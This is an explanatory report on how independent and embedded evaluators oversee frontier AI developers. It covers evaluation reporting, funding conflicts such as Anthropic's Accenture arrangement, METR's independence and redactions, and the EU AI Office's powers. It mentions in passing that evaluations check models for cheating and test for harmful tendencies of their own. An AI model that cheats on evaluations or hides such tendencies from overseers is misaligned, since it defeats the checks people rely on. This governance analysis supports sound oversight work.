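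OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether a test supports a claim about what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or how it compares with another model. Each kind of claim needs a different set-up. When the UK institute raised the budget for a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising. The smaller budget would be fine for comparing two models, but it would badly understate what either could do. OpenAI also wants reports to describe the tested configuration, the budget, and the checks for cheating, refusals and leaked answers. It does not say how outsiders should test a model for harmful tendencies of its own, which is the harder problem and the one Apollo works on.

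Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators with access may achieve little if they have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public, which is assurance in the sense used here. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Quarterly reports would work well for assessing a developer's monitoring and security, but they would arrive too late to stop a bad update like Grok's, which lasted 16 hours.

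### Who pays, and what evaluators may publish

The main evaluators are funded differently. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access and tokens. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named in September as an embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, but neither exists yet.

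On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture doesn't meet it. Several signatories also have a stake, because they run evaluation organisations that would compete for the work. But the condition is reasonable, because a firm that sells services built on Claude could lose money by reporting that Claude is unsafe.

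METR has no such contract, but SE Gyges (2026) still argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

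There is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left that out. Friendly relations could still influence which questions METR asks, and readers cannot check whether they do.

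The point about size is stronger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That much work may be enough for one question, but it couldn't cover every model, update and safeguard at a company of Anthropic's size.

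The same study shows why the right to publish matters. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and list what was missing, so readers know what it concluded and that they can't check it. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off.

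The terms for the embedded team are better. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, although it could veto what the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues published. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes these terms. How much they help will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture", which could cover much of what an evaluator learns from watching a model in training.

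Gyges's last objection, about authority, still stands. METR is at Anthropic with Anthropic's agreement and can't stop a release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can restrict a model or fine its provider. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus has widened the office's enforcement role.
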